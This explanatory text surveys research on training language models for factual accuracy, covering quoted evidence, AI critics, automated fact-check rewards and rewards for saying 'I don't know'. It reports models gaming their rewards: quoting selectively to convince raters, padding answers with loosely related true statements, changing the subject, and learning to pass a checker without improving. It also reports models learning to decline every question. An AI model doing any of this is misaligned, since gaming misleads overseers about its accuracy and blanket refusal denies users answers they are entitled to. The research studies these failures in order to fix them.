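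*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that made evidence easier to check by giving a short answer with one quotation. The software forced the quotation to match the source word for word. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 requests for an explanation. When GopherCite declined the 30% or so of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

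But a genuine quotation can support a false claim. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. They gave the same marks to 59.3% of its answers on TruthfulQA as a whole, but only 22.2% of all its answers were true and informative, about the same as the original model without quotations (21.2%).

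Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring the model to support its answers with quotes. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer. But when asked how much of their brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it found an article debunking the myth.

Selective quotation is harder to catch. A model trained on these ratings is rewarded for finding a passage that convinces the rater, even if most of the evidence contradicts it. GopherCite's reward model was given only the chosen quotation, as a user would be, so it could not penalise GopherCite for leaving out the next paragraph. Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to look for evidence on both sides of a claim, which would give the rater evidence that a selective quotation leaves out.

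### An AI critic beside the rater

A second model can look for mistakes in an answer instead of supplying evidence for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques of those programs were good.

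CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers, but they show that first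 contractors missed some serious errors and that the critic could point to them.

In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewer did not confirm a serious problem. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

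Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer problems than the critic alone and wrote more thorough critiques than contractors without help. They often deleted the critic's comments but added their own less often, so they were likely to miss any error that the critic missed. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, and they warn that consistent new biases from the critic could make the result worse.

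### Preferences from an automatic fact-check

Checking long answers by hand is expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used software instead of a human rater.

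For each prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote six or ten answers. GPT-3.5 split each answer into individual claims, and a small model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The answer with the larger share of supported claims counted as the preferred one in each pair. The researchers then trained the Llama model on these pairs with DPO, the usual method, so only the source of the preferences had changed.

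The table compares the result with Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta had trained on human preferences.

| Model | Wrong claims in biographies | Wrong claims in medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 trained on fact-checked pairs | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat with fact-checked pairs added | 16.9% | 31.8% |

The error rate was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. The gains are smaller in the last row, which is closer to what a developer with an existing chatbot could expect.

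A model trained against a checker can learn to pass its checks without becoming more accurate, so Tian and colleagues also asked people to check answers from an older Llama model against the relevant Wikipedia article. Their checks confirmed the improvement, with accuracy rising from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. However, GPT-4 judged most of the sampled answers less conversational than before. The method also depends on a good reference text, so the researchers chose people and illnesses with Wikipedia pages.

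A second version needed no reference. It turned each claim into a question, such as where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and had a model answer it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. This version also reduced errors, but by less. A misconception the model repeats every time still scores as highly as a well-known fact.

### Several narrow scores instead of one

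When each answer is judged as a whole, training rewards everything in the preferred one, including any wrong dates. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead checks each sentence for accuracy, so the model learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

Scoring only accuracy creates a different problem, because the safest way to avoid errors is to say little or to change the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this while training Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The Meta team therefore combined three scores:

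reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web search results support. The first term measures precision. The 1 in its denominator prevents division by zero and discourages very short answers. A single supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.90. The second term rewards detail. R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

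The table shows averages over six sets of questions. Precision is the share of claims with support. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, a separate judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Scores in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
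| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The models in the second and third rows have the highest precision, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. The third model had padded its answers with true but loosely related statements. Adding the relevance score largely fixed this but lowered precision by a few points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a factual checklist, a preference score for readability and a penalty for length.

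Almost a third of the claims still lacked support after training that rewarded precision and relevance. Chen and colleagues estimated that having people check the results would cost about $4 per answer, and they did not do it. They measured precision with a version of the checker that supplied the reward, so some of the gain could reflect that checker's quirks.

A rubric breaks the judgement down further, into a list of points specific to one question. For the question about 2006, it might treat naming George W. Bush as essential, mentioning his second term as important, and placing him in his first term as a pitfall. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses lists of 7 to 20 such points for questions in medicine and science. Because rubrics written by people are scarce in these fields, AI models wrote them from existing reference answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement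 Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses guidance from subject specialists instead. In either case, a rubric protects only against the errors its writer thought of. If it lists only the president's name and term, an answer that gets both right but invents a treaty will not be penalised for the treaty.

### Rewards that leave room for "I don't know"

A model can also avoid a false answer by declining to answer, if the reward does not treat declining as failure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the general form of such a reward, in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a false answer earns −λ. Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests, and the paper applies it to training. They point out that several Indian entrance exams already deduct marks for wrong answers. Answering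 has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 75% for λ = 3.

*TruthRL* uses λ = 1. Its training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. The table shows this calculation for two invented groups of eight answers.

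| Group | Average reward | Correct answer | "I don't know" | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 false, 2 declined | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 correct, 2 false, 2 declined | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Training favors declining in the first group, where false answers outnumber correct ones, but not in the second. If declining received the same −1 as a false answer, the first group's average would be −0.5. Declining and answering falsely would then both score 0.5 below the average, and the model would learn to stop declining.

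The experiments with Llama 3.1 8B show this effect. The model answered factual questions from the CRAG test, using retrieved documents. The share of questions it declined is calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
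| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

A developer who cares only about correct answers would choose the third row. TruthRL is 3.7 points less accurate than that row but halves the share of false answers. The trade-off is worse when the model has no documents and must rely on the knowledge stored in its weights. In that setting, Qwen2.5 7B's false answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its correct answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

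This kind of training can also make a model decline too often or fail to teach it to decline at all. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only false answers and refusals, so the refusals always receive the highest reward. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small Granite model that received a reward of 0.3 for declining learned to decline every medical multiple-choice question. With the same reward, Qwen3 4B declined 41% of them, and its rate of false answers was 10.3%, compared with as much as 32.5% under other settings. The method failed on open-ended questions because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

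Some researchers therefore adjust the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search the web, first estimates the chance p that the model will answer a training question correctly. The model then receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a false one and about 1 − p for declining. When p is 0.9, answering earns 0.9 on average and declining earns about 0.1. When p is 0.2, answering earns 0.2 on average and declining earns about 0.8. As with a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining, the model should answer when p is above 0.5, but the difference in average reward between answering and declining is twice as large. *TIAR* (2026) uses an equivalent rule on a scale from −1 to 1.

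Such estimates can go out of date as the model improves. TruthRL tried adding a fixed list of questions that the model could not answer before training, and found no benefit beyond that of the simple reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) instead favours having the model always answer, with a reward that also scores how well its stated confidence matches the outcome.

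### When an AI judge replaces the rater

Most of these methods use one AI model to judge another, and people chose or wrote much of the judge's standard. For Tian and colleagues, the standard came from Wikipedia, and for TruthRL it came from an answer key. The relevance score of Chen and colleagues had no outside source. The original Llama model produced it by comparing the new answer with one of its own, so the standard was whatever that model had learned to rate as good.

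Judging an answer is much easier with a reference to check it against. TruthRL's rate of false answers stayed between 18.2% and 20.2% no matter which of three AI judges graded them against the answer key. Chen and colleagues decided against simply asking a model whether a long answer was accurate, because even the best models made too many mistakes. A more capable judge does not always help. When Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, they got worse training pairs than with a simple comparison of the words.

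AI judges can share human biases towards length and confidence. Reward models can learn raters' preference for confident answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues. A general-purpose model asked which answer is better may have learned the same preference from its own post-training, though this is less well established. Lambert considers biases towards length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy.

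Automatic fact-checkers can have the opposite bias, toward short answers. Deleting doubtful statements raises the share of true ones, so the more accurate of two answers is often the shorter one. When Chen and colleagues built preference pairs for DPO, they kept the lengths within about 10% of each other so that the model wouldn't learn to favor short answers. A checker that reduces an answer to bare claims may also ignore whether the answer hedged them, and then it neither rewards nor penalizes a confident tone.

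A judge's bias affects every answer the judge scores, so it does not average out as raters' independent mistakes can. People therefore still have to audit the judge on a sample, as Tian and colleagues did. People also write rubrics and reference answers, and settle cases where the judge's verdict conflicts with the evidence. According to Lambert, developers now use much of their human effort to write prompts and create tasks that are difficult for the strongest models.

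### Which answers software can check

Automatic rewards work best when a question has one correct answer that is easy to recognise. The table shows roughly which kind of feedback suits which kind of question.

| Task | What software can check | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known result | Whether the final answer matches | Whether an informal argument for it is sound |
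| Writing a program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Following a rule, such as starting each sentence with "g" | Whether the text obeys the rule | Whether the text is any good |
| Short factual question | Whether the answer matches the key | Whether the key is correct and up to date |
| Long factual answer | Whether sources support each claim | Whether the sources are reliable and the answer omits anything important |
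| Contested question | Whether the individual facts have support | Whether the answer describes the main views fairly |

Some true statements are hard to check even though nobody disputes them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. No single passage is likely to confirm this, so a checker would have to go through the occupations of all the presidents. Statistical claims about large collections of documents are hard to check for the same reason.

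The accuracy of feedback on long answers depends heavily on which sources the checker trusts. Search results include unreliable pages, but Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would solve the problem, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject. Nakano and colleagues had to write their own rules for how much raters should trust different kinds of sources, and did not expect everyone to agree with them. An automatic checker also needs such rules, and applies them to every answer it scores.
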